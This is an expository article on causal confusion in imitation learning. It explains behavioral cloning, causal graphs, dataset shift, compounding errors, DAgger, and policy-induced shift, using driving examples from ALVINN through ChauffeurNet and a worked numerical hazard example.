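# Causal confusion in imitation learning and how a policy shifts its own inputs

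## Imitation, causes and correlates, and the usual kinds of dataset shift

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Causal confusion occurs when the program relies on something that correlates with the expert's actions but doesn't influence them. The program then predicts the expert's actions well on recordings but performs badly when it acts on its own. Researchers have studied the problem in driving, video games and robot arms, and still disagree about how much of it causality explains and how much results from a shortage of the right data.

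The usual illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks of identical design are trained to drive a car from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A's input is an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Network B's input is the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings closely, but on the road B drives well and A does not, despite having more information, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. When A is driving, nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and A does not brake for a pedestrian. The example is hypothetical, but it contains most of the subject's main ideas, and stating it exactly takes only a few terms.

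### Learning to act from recordings

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The observation at time step $t$ is $x_t$, the action is $a_t$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses action $a$ on observing $x$. For a car, $x_t$ might be a camera frame and $a_t$ the steering angle and pedal positions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's observation-action pairs. A rollout is a run in which the learned policy chooses the actions.

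People use imitation learning because showing a robot what to do is often easier than having it optimize a reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a reward is hard to write down and that the optimizer may exploit the formula in ways nobody wanted. Learning by trial and error also takes many trials, some of them costly or unsafe. However, the same textbook notes that a demonstration contains much that is irrelevant to the task, and someone or something has to work out which parts matter.

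Behavioral cloning is the most direct way to learn from demonstrations: it trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded action from the recorded observation. The engineer collects a dataset of $N$ pairs $(x_i, a_i)$, picks a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ (the weights of a neural network, say), and adjusts $\theta$ to minimize a loss averaged over the pairs. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the expert did:

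$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

When the actions form a short list, such as "brake" and "do not brake", this is the cross-entropy loss familiar from classification. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, suppose that the policy outputs a normal distribution with mean $f_\theta(x)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \frac{(a - f_\theta(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

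and minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing the squared error between the predicted and the recorded action. That is the form in which *Point Policy* (2025), a paper on robot manipulation, states the cloning objective. Other choices exist, among them absolute error and hinge loss, and the differences between them matter little here. What does matter is that any input that helps to predict $a_i$ lowers the loss, whatever the reason that it helps.

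According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), cloning also assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations reveal the correct action for any given state.

To check a cloned policy before letting it act, engineers measure its held-out error, the prediction error on expert demonstrations that they kept out of training. They need fresh examples because a model that has simply memorized its training set can score perfectly there and know nothing about anything else. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, work out what such a test can establish for a classifier $f$ that somebody has already settled on. The fraction of mistakes on $n$ fresh examples,

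$$\epsilon_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

is an estimate of the population error, which is the probability that $f$ errs on a new example from the same source. The standard deviation of the estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. About 2,500 examples therefore bring one standard deviation down to a single percentage point, and about 10,000 put the estimate within a point of the truth with 95% confidence. (A stricter bound, which holds for finite samples, asks for roughly 15,000.)

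These counts assume independent draws. Video frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames from a handful of drives carry much less information than the formula suggests, and a sensible split holds out whole drives. Even a perfect estimate applies only to the situations that come up while the expert is driving. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs by itself, because success depends on the demonstrations' coverage, the extent to which they contain the states the policy will meet.

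### Trajectories and where a policy spends its time

To speak of "the situations that come up while the expert is driving" with any precision, one needs the probability of a whole run. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence $x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_T, a_T, x_{T+1}$. When policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, the trajectory has probability

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p(x_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t).$$

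*Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies* (2025) writes the expert's trajectories this way, and Gammelli and colleagues give the same product for any policy. The factor $p(x_1)$ describes where a run begins. The transition factor $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$ describes how the world responds, such as how fast the car slows on a wet road or what the pedestrian does next. When the learned policy replaces the expert, only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ change.

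The formula requires $x_t$ to contain everything about the present that affects what happens next. Strictly speaking, such an $x_t$ is a state, and an observation may contain less. For example, a single camera frame shows where the pedestrian is but not how fast the car is going. Designers often add earlier frames to supply this missing information, and many of the problems discussed in later sections begin with those frames.

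From the trajectory probability one can read off how often a policy visits each state. Let $d^{\pi}_t(x)$ be the probability that a run under $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $t$. At the start $d^{\pi}_1(x) = p(x)$, the starting distribution above, and after that

$$d^{\pi}_{t+1}(x') = \sum_{x}\sum_{a} d^{\pi}_t(x)\,\pi(a \mid x)\,p(x' \mid x, a),$$

with integrals in place of sums when states and actions are continuous. The average over the run, $d^{\pi}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^{\pi}_t(x)$, is the state distribution of the policy: the share of its time that it can expect to spend in state $x$.

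The demonstrations are sampled from $d^{\pi_E}$, the distribution of states the expert $\pi_E$ visits, so held-out error estimates the policy's average mistake on those states. When the learned policy $\pi$ acts, its states come from $d^{\pi}$ instead. For example, a car that brakes a moment later than the expert would is closer to the pedestrian at the next step than the expert usually gets. Policy-induced shift is the change in the input distribution that occurs because the learned policy is acting instead of the expert.

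### Causes, correlates and do(X)

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect, with no way of following the arrows round in a circle. The variables with arrows into $X$ are the parents of $X$. Once the parents have their values, the rest of what determines $X$ is noise peculiar to $X$, and the joint probability of all the variables breaks into one factor for each: $p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, introduce the machinery at length. For the dashboard it takes five variables, because the light in the current frame shows what the driver's foot did a moment ago:

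```
pedestrian before  →  pedestrian now  →  brake now
        ↓
   brake before    →  light now
```

No arrow runs from the light to the brake, because a human driver brakes in response to the road and not the dashboard. The light and the braking are still correlated in the recordings. When a pedestrian in the way makes her brake, the light comes on, and a moment later the pedestrian is usually still there, so she is still braking. The light is a nuisance correlate, an input that is correlated with the expert's action in the demonstrations but does not influence it.

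The two are correlated because of a confounder, a variable that influences both an input and the expert's action. Here the confounder is the pedestrian's presence a moment earlier. A fuller graph would include more confounders, since earlier braking also changes the car's speed, and speed affects what the driver does next. De Haan and colleagues combine these into a single confounder made up of the previous state and action.

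A confounder is observed if the learner receives it as input and hidden if it doesn't. The pedestrian is observed if the camera records her at every step. If a roof pillar blocks the camera's view but not the driver's, she is hidden from the learner, and the light may then be its best evidence of her. Kaddour and colleagues describe a medical parallel in which a doctor gives an expensive treatment to the very ill and a cheap one to patients who are nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive one will be associated with worse outcomes, and a model that isn't given the patients' earlier condition will probably use that association. They argue that for pure prediction it would be wasteful to ignore a pattern that holds. However, the pattern may no longer hold once the model is in use.

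An intervention, written $do(X)$, sets the variable $X$ from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. This deletes every arrow into $X$ in the graph and removes the factor for $X$ from the product, leaving the other factors alone. The same survey gives an example similar to the dashboard one, in which an espresso machine has a barometer that shows the pressure in its boiler. Someone can learn roughly what the pressure is by reading the barometer, but breaking it and forcing its needle to zero neither reveals the pressure nor changes it.

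The same calculation works for the brake light. Let $w_0$ and $a_0$ stand for the pedestrian and the braking of a moment ago, and $w$, $l$ and $a$ for the pedestrian, the light and the braking now. The graph gives

$$p(w_0, a_0, w, l, a) = p(w_0)\,p(a_0 \mid w_0)\,p(w \mid w_0)\,p(l \mid a_0)\,p(a \mid w).$$

Suppose that someone goes through the recordings and keeps only the frames in which the light is on. In those frames the driver was braking a moment before, so most of them have a pedestrian in them. Among these frames the probability of braking is

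$$p(a \mid l = \text{on}) = \sum_{w} p(a \mid w)\,p(w \mid l = \text{on}),$$

and for $a = \text{brake}$ it comes out close to one. Now suppose that a mechanic wires the light so that it burns all the time. The factor $p(l \mid a_0)$ drops out, the sums over $w_0$ and $a_0$ go through, and what remains is

$$p(a \mid do(l = \text{on})) = \sum_{w} p(a \mid w)\,p(w) = p(a).$$

The driver brakes as often as she did before the mechanic came. The two expressions differ only in how they weight the presence of a pedestrian. The first uses how often a pedestrian appears in frames with the light on, and the second uses how often one appears across all frames. If pedestrians are rare, the gap is very large.

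One can sometimes compute the second quantity from recordings, without a mechanic. Kaddour and colleagues explain that if the graph is known and no confounder is hidden, one can compute an interventional probability from ordinary data by adjusting for suitable variables. Here the adjustment gives $\sum_w p(a \mid l, w)\,p(w)$. The recordings must then include frames in which the light is on and the road is clear, such as the moment just after the pedestrian has reached the curb. Such frames are few, and without them one can't estimate $p(a \mid l, w)$ for a clear road with the light on.

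Knowing the graph is the harder condition. Kaddour and colleagues borrow an example that links the season, a sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. A graph with the arrows reversed, so that slipperiness leads to rain, can fit the statistics exactly as well as the original. We know that a slippery pavement doesn't make it rain, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and the loss doesn't provide it to a clone fitted only to recordings. De Haan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a clone can therefore mistake an effect of the expert's actions for their cause.

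### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Statisticians had names for mismatches between training and test data well before anyone applied them to driving policies trained by behavioral cloning. Suppose the training pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$ come from a source distribution $p_S(x, y)$, and the test pairs come from a target distribution $p_T(x, y)$. In behavioral cloning, $X$ is the observation and $Y$ is the expert's action. Any joint distribution factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the standard kinds of shift by which factor changes.

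Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$, while the rule from input to label stays the same, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the example of a survey that reaches some groups of people less easily than others, although the resulting model should classify everybody equally well. The remedy is to weight each training example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, so that people the survey seldom reached count for more. This fails for people the survey never reached, because the denominator is zero. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter in Zhang and colleagues' online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states this limit and also describes a company that trained a roadside detector for cars on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognize that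 texture. It did very well on test images from the same engine but was useless in a real car. Roboticists, including Gammelli and colleagues, also use "covariate shift" for the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's, though people disagree about how well the term fits there.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is the converse of covariate shift. The label frequencies change, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of diagnosis from symptoms, where a disease may become more prevalent from one year to the next while its symptoms stay the same. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* call this setting anti-causal because the model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effects. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption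 when the input causes the label. A driver's camera frame contains both a cause of braking, the pedestrian, and an effect of it, the light.

Concept shift changes the rule relating inputs to labels, so that $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$ and the same input calls for a different label. For example, Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a translation system trained in one region will pick the wrong word in another. Definitions vary a little. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) reports a popular taxonomy in which either $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same, or $p(x \mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as a change in both $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x \mid y)$, and adds that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. If the labels "cat"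 and "dog" were swapped, for instance, the photographs would look the same as before, and no one could detect the change without new labels.

All three definitions share an assumption that their authors seldom need to state. The test distribution $p_T$ may be unknown, and it may be far from $p_S$, but it is already there before anyone chooses the model. Dive into Deep Learning speaks of a "passive prediction setting". The error that a model $f$ will make in use, for a loss function $\ell$, is

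$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $f$ appears inside the loss and nowhere in $p_T$. Two engineers who train two different models can therefore compare them on the same test examples, and neither model has any effect on which examples those are.

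## Cloned drivers from 1989 to early 2019: compounding errors, and extra inputs that hurt

A cloned driver's actions affect the inputs it is tested on. Dean Pomerleau ran into this at the end of the 1980s, when he trained a neural network to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, described a network with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 held a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and 256 held a coarse image from a laser range finder. The last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. A layer of 29 hidden units connected the inputs to 45 steering outputs, ranging from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction of the most active output.

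Pomerleau trained this first version without any human driving. He used 1,200 simulated pictures of roads at many positions and angles, and labeled each with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead. The training set therefore included views from a badly placed van, along with the steering needed to correct its position. On new simulated pictures, the network came within two output units of the right answer about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-meter path through the campus woods at half a meter per second.

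Simulated roads were slow to produce and differed from real ones, so Pomerleau wanted the network to learn by watching a person drive. He had already warned in the 1989 paper that the network would need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A good driver provides almost no examples of recovery because she keeps to the middle of the road. Her recordings contain no views from half a meter off center, so the policy gets no guidance when it drifts there.

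By 1990 Pomerleau had a solution, and his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported that the van could learn from a human driver in under five minutes. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the method. For every camera image, software generated 14 more by shifting the picture sideways in steps of 0.25 meters, seven to the left and seven to the right. It moved the nearby pixels at the bottom further than the distant ones at the top to keep the perspective correct. It also adjusted the steering label on each image to allow for the shift. The images with the largest shifts showed the road as it would look from 1.75 meters to one side, and their labels specified a turn back toward the center.

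Long straight roads caused a separate problem, because a network trained on thousands of similar images in a row loses its ability to take curves. Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 road scenes and replaced 15 of them each time a new image came in. He discarded the ten scenes the network already handled best and five others at random. After about 50 rounds, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

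Shifting images works when the engineer knows both what the camera would have shown from the other position and what a good driver would do there. For a van slightly off-center on an empty road, the engineer can work out both from geometry. That is much harder when the mistake is something like braking too late behind another car. Engineers still went on cloning human drivers from camera images. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained NVIDIA's convolutional network to steer from raw pixels.

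### How a 1% error rate can ruin a whole run

The missing recoveries have a price, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how high it can go. Mistakes compound, they showed, and the worst-case cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem in a convenient form. Suppose that each step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost that policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert in a state drawn from $d^{\pi_E}$, the distribution of states that the expert visits. Then

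$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is measured on the states the expert visits, not the states the learner visits. Held-out error therefore estimates $\varepsilon$, provided that it counts disagreements with the expert.

The bound is easy to derive for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. Let the expert and the clone start in the same place and meet the same chance events. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the probability that the clone would disagree with the expert at step $t$ of the expert's run, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Until their first disagreement, the two are in identical states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After it the clone may be somewhere the expert never goes, where the demonstrations guarantee nothing, and at worst it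 pays the full cost of 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end, while the expert pays nothing. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other comes from the number of steps over which that mistake can keep causing errors.

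With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, a clone whose mistakes each affected only one step would average $T\varepsilon = 1$ more failed step than the expert. The bound is $T^2\varepsilon = 100$ extra failed steps, the most possible in a 100-step run. A clone can reach this bound if it always errs at the first step but would never err at any later step of the expert's run. Its average error rate is 1%, but if the first error takes it over a cliff, it fails at all 100 steps. If it instead has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, with the same cliff, the expected number of failed steps falls to $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)$, or about 37.

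Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that does not involve a cliff. A program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item, and makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$. At test time it receives its own previous output instead. The expected number of wrong outputs is then

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

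which for the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$ comes to about 29. A wrong output becomes the next input, so one slip leads to another.

How much of the worst case a real driver pays depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for an error rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that the learned policy itself visits. Suppose that taking one wrong action, and then letting the expert finish the run, never adds more than $u$ to the total cost. Then

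$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If an expert can correct a small drift within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the wrong action is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic cost is back. (Later theorists worked out when a clone can avoid the quadratic cost even without asking the expert for anything more.)

### DAgger

The second bound is only useful to someone who can get the error down on the learner's own states, and nobody knows what those states are until the learner has acted. Ross and Bagnell had proposed two ways round this in 2010. One trained a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. The other, called SMILe, built up a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. With Gordon, they then replaced both with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which returns a single policy:

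1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The engineer lets the latest policy act and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action that he or she would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds the labeled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The engineer goes back to step 2, and after the last round keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

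Step 3 is an expert query, which means asking the expert what to do in a state that the learner has chosen or reached. In a more general version, the expert also takes the controls at random for a fraction of the time in step 2, and that fraction shrinks each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

The guarantee uses a result about repeated decisions. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ be the policies from $N$ rounds and $\ell(x, \pi)$ the loss of $\pi$ in state $x$, measured against the expert's label. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average loss of the best single policy in the learner's class over the states from all the rounds together. If the learner acts alone when it collects data,

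$$\min_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi_i}}[\ell(x,\pi_i)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi_i}}[\ell(x,\pi_i)] \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N.$$

The left side is the best policy's loss on the states it visits itself, which can't exceed the average loss across all the policies. The term $\gamma_N$ is the regret, which is how much higher that average loss is than the best fixed policy's would have been in hindsight. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining each round on all the data collected so far makes the regret shrink toward zero over the rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy in the sequence satisfies $J(\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$, where the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$.

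This version of the result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the theorem requires a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$. Strong convexity holds for the regularized linear policies in the paper's driving experiment but not, in general, for neural networks. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon_N$, which depends on whether the expert is realizable, meaning that some policy in the learner's class can reproduce the expert's behavior exactly from the learner's inputs.

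Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A person provided the labels, about a thousand per lap. Training the plain clone on more of the expert's laps did not improve it, since the laps were nearly all alike and contained no mistakes. After 20 rounds, the SMILe policy still fell about twice a lap. By round 15, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell.

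In Super Mario Bros., the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but DAgger collected labels for those positions, and later policies learned from them to jump free.

The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, and it could answer any number of queries. A human expert has to judge, round after round, the right action in situations that someone else drove into. On a real road the half-trained policy also has to drive, which is expensive or dangerous when it drives badly. Waymo's engineers said they wanted to avoid having to expose demonstrators to new states. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) still treats limited expert data as a practical constraint on interactive methods and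 uses additional offline data to ease it.

### When past motion made driving worse

Compounding errors explain why a clone that makes small errors on the expert's states can make large ones when it drives on its own. They don't obviously explain why a clone with more information and a lower held-out error would drive worse. Yet several teams concluded that it was a mistake to give the policy the car's recent motion, even though that information seems useful.

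Pomerleau had encountered a small version of this problem in 1989. Besides steering, ALVINN predicted whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and this prediction became an input for the next image. The answer rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned to copy the previous value instead of using the image. To prevent this, Pomerleau set that input randomly early in training and supplied the true value only after the network had learned to infer it from the image.

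In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, Muller, Ben and colleagues (2005) argued that earlier frames would harm a network learning to steer. Their robot, a 50-centimeter truck with two cameras, learned to avoid obstacles from about 95,000 pairs of images labeled with a human operator's steering. They gave the network only the current pair, although several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect. They reasoned that because steering is smooth, the current rate of turn predicts the driver's next steering angle extremely well, and a network could calculate that rate from successive frames. It would then learn to continue whatever turn it was making, and the robot would go round in circles.

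They argued this without reporting an experiment with multiple frames. The robot they built shows that held-out error can be a poor measure of driving. Its steering fell into a different category (left, straight or right) from the operator's on 35.8% of the test frames, yet it avoided obstacles well at two meters per second. Many of the disagreements were harmless, as when the operator went round a tree on one side and the network steered to the other.

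Thirteen years later Waymo, the self-driving car company, met the same problem with far more data. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on some 60 days of continuous human driving. Its input was an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the other vehicles and a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. They observed that a network can predict the driver's next positions by extending the trail, without learning what made the driver act. In their example, a recorded car about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network may learn to stop only when the trail shows it slowing down. When the network drives, the trail records its own motion, so nothing prompts it to start slowing down and the car never stops.

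Their remedy was to drop the trail from half the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. On those examples the network had to predict the driver's motion from the rest of the scene. In simulation, the final model responded correctly to stop signs in 20 scenarios run with and without the signs in the drawing, and to other vehicles in another 20 run with and without them. But every model Bansal and colleagues tested used the dropout, so we can't tell from their results how badly a network with the full trail would have driven or how much of the improvement came from dropping it.

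Dropping the trail alone did not produce a good driver. The model with only dropout added recovered in none of the 20 scenarios that started it off-center, and it hit a parked car in about half of another 20. Bansal and colleagues therefore added synthetic mistakes, much as Pomerleau had. They moved the car's position in a recorded drive by up to half a meter in each direction, turned its heading by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human driver had ended up. They also penalized collisions and leaving the road, and switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples. The resulting model recovered in every off-center scenario and hit the parked car in about 10% of the trials, but it made larger errors than the first model on held-out human driving.

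Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, compared driving policies with and without the car's past positions as input, which the earlier work had not done. They trained the policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Each policy received the view through the windshield and an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians. Some policies also received the car's past positions, drawn in the overhead picture. Wang and colleagues in effect ran the comparison twice, once with the direction of travel at the top of the picture and once with north at the top.

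| Overhead picture | Past positions | Held-out "perplexity" | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel at top | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Travel at top | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at top | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at top | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The reported "perplexity" is the cloning loss on held-out data, meaning the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. Adding past positions lowered it from 0.989 to 0.834, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability the policy gave to the expert's action rose from about 37% to 43%. By the usual test, the policy with past positions was clearly the better imitator. But when it drove, the distance between interventions fell by almost half, and interventions and collisions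 per 100 meters roughly doubled.

The result is the same with either orientation and on all three measures of driving. A single row would be weak evidence, because interventions and collisions varied so much between runs that the spreads overlap. Adding a road map also shortened the distance, to 218.94 and 213.79, but it did not improve the held-out score, so only past positions made the policy better at predicting the expert and worse at driving.

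Wang and colleagues had disturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds and recorded how it recovered, so both policies learned from examples of getting back on course. A lack of recoveries in the data is therefore not a sufficient explanation. If the policy with past positions made fewer mistakes on the expert's states, the quadratic bound gives it a better worst case, but the bound can't show which of the two policies will come closer to its own worst case. Wang and colleagues blamed behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution. An overfitted model, in the usual sense, does badly on fresh data from the same source, but the policy with past positions did better on such data.

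Feeding a policy's own output back to it can sometimes help. In a handwriting experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a program to read words one letter at a time. It got 82% of letters right when it read each one separately. When it also received the previous letter (the correct one in training, its own guess at test time), its accuracy rose to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which no earlier guess could change. The Mario clone, by contrast, had its last six actions among its inputs, so it may have stayed against obstacles partly because it was copying its own failure to jump. The Mario experiment can't separate this from the lack of demonstrations next to an obstacle. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues proposed a causal explanation for cases in which information about past motion makes a policy worse.

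## The 2019 diagnosis: the clone mistakes effects for causes

De Haan and colleagues argued that policies given past motion as input drive badly because behavioral cloning does not account for what caused the expert's actions. Past actions leave traces in the current input, such as a lit brake light, and a cloned policy will use these traces to predict the next action even when they did not influence the expert's decision.

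De Haan and colleagues first presented the idea at a workshop in 2018, under the name causal confusion. They renamed it causal misidentification in the final 2019 version, but most later writers kept the original name.

### The causal graph

In De Haan and colleagues' graph, the learner's input at time $t$ is a list of variables $X^t = (X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n)$, and the expert's action is $A^t$. The previous state and action form one variable, $Z^t = (X^{t-1}, A^{t-1})$, which has an arrow to every current input. Some of these inputs have an arrow to $A^t$ and are called causes (the pedestrian, in the dashboard example). The rest are called nuisance variables (the light). The learner isn't given these labels. Each input may or may not have an arrow to the action, so there are $2^n$ possible graphs.

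The confounder $Z^t$ can make a nuisance variable correlate with the action. According to the 2018 version, this correlation is real, not an artifact of a small sample, so a policy that relies on it will also do well on new recordings of the same expert.

When the policy drives, the previous action inside $Z^t$ is the policy's own, so the light is no longer evidence of what an expert saw. But the expert's reasons for braking haven't changed. She would make the same decision on a given stretch of road no matter who had been driving. De Haan and colleagues concluded that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible to the shift.

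### A hazard, a camera and a light

A small example with numbers shows how the wrong input can win even when the recordings are unlimited. At each time step a hazard on the road is either on or off, and from one step to the next it switches with probability 0.05. The expert always knows the state of the hazard and brakes exactly when it is on. Braking has no effect on the hazard. The learner receives two inputs:

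- a camera reading, which is right about the hazard 90% of the time, with independent errors at each step
- a light, which shows the action taken at the previous step.

```
hazard before  →  hazard now  →  expert brakes now
      ↓                ↓
brake before      camera now
      ↓
  light now
```

In the demonstrations, the light shows what the expert did one step ago. That is also the right action now unless the hazard has just switched, so the light matches the expert's current action 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the camera.

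A learner with both inputs has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose that the light is on and the camera reads "clear". Either the hazard is still there and the camera is wrong, which has probability $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$, or the hazard has just gone and the camera is right, which has probability $0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.045$. The probability that the expert is braking is therefore

$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045} \approx 0.68,$$

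and the better guess is to brake. The opposite disagreement works the same way, and when the two inputs agree there is nothing to decide. The best prediction of the expert's action from both inputs is thus simply to follow the light. It is right 95% of the time on held-out demonstrations, against 90% for a policy with only the camera. The cloning loss favors the extra input too. At its lowest possible value, the average negative log-likelihood is about 0.12 with both inputs and 0.33 with the camera alone.

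Now let the learned policy drive, always taking the action that it rates as more likely. It does whatever the light shows, the light shows what it did last, and so it repeats its first action forever. Suppose that the first action, at step 0, was right, and let $q_t$ be the probability that the policy's action at step $t$ agrees with what the expert would do. The two agree at the next step if they agree now and the hazard stays as it is, or if they disagree now and the hazard switches:

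$$q_{t+1} = 0.95\,q_t + 0.05\,(1 - q_t), \qquad q_0 = 1,$$

which gives

$$q_t = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^t.$$

Agreement falls to 67% at step 10 and 56% at step 20, then approaches 50%, which is chance. It averages about 55% over a 100-step run. The policy with only the camera stays at 90% throughout.

How well the light indicates the right action depends on who is driving:

| Driver | Camera matches the right action | Light matches the right action |
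|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 95% |
| Camera-only policy | 90% | 86% |
| Light-following policy, step 10 | 90% | 67% |
| Light-following policy, step 20 | 90% | 56% |

The 86% comes from a light that shows the camera-only policy's last action. That action was right 90% of the time, and the hazard has stayed the same since then 95% of the time, so the light is right with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. Its accuracy drops much further under the policy that follows the light. This is a small example of policy-induced shift, and held-out error can't detect it.

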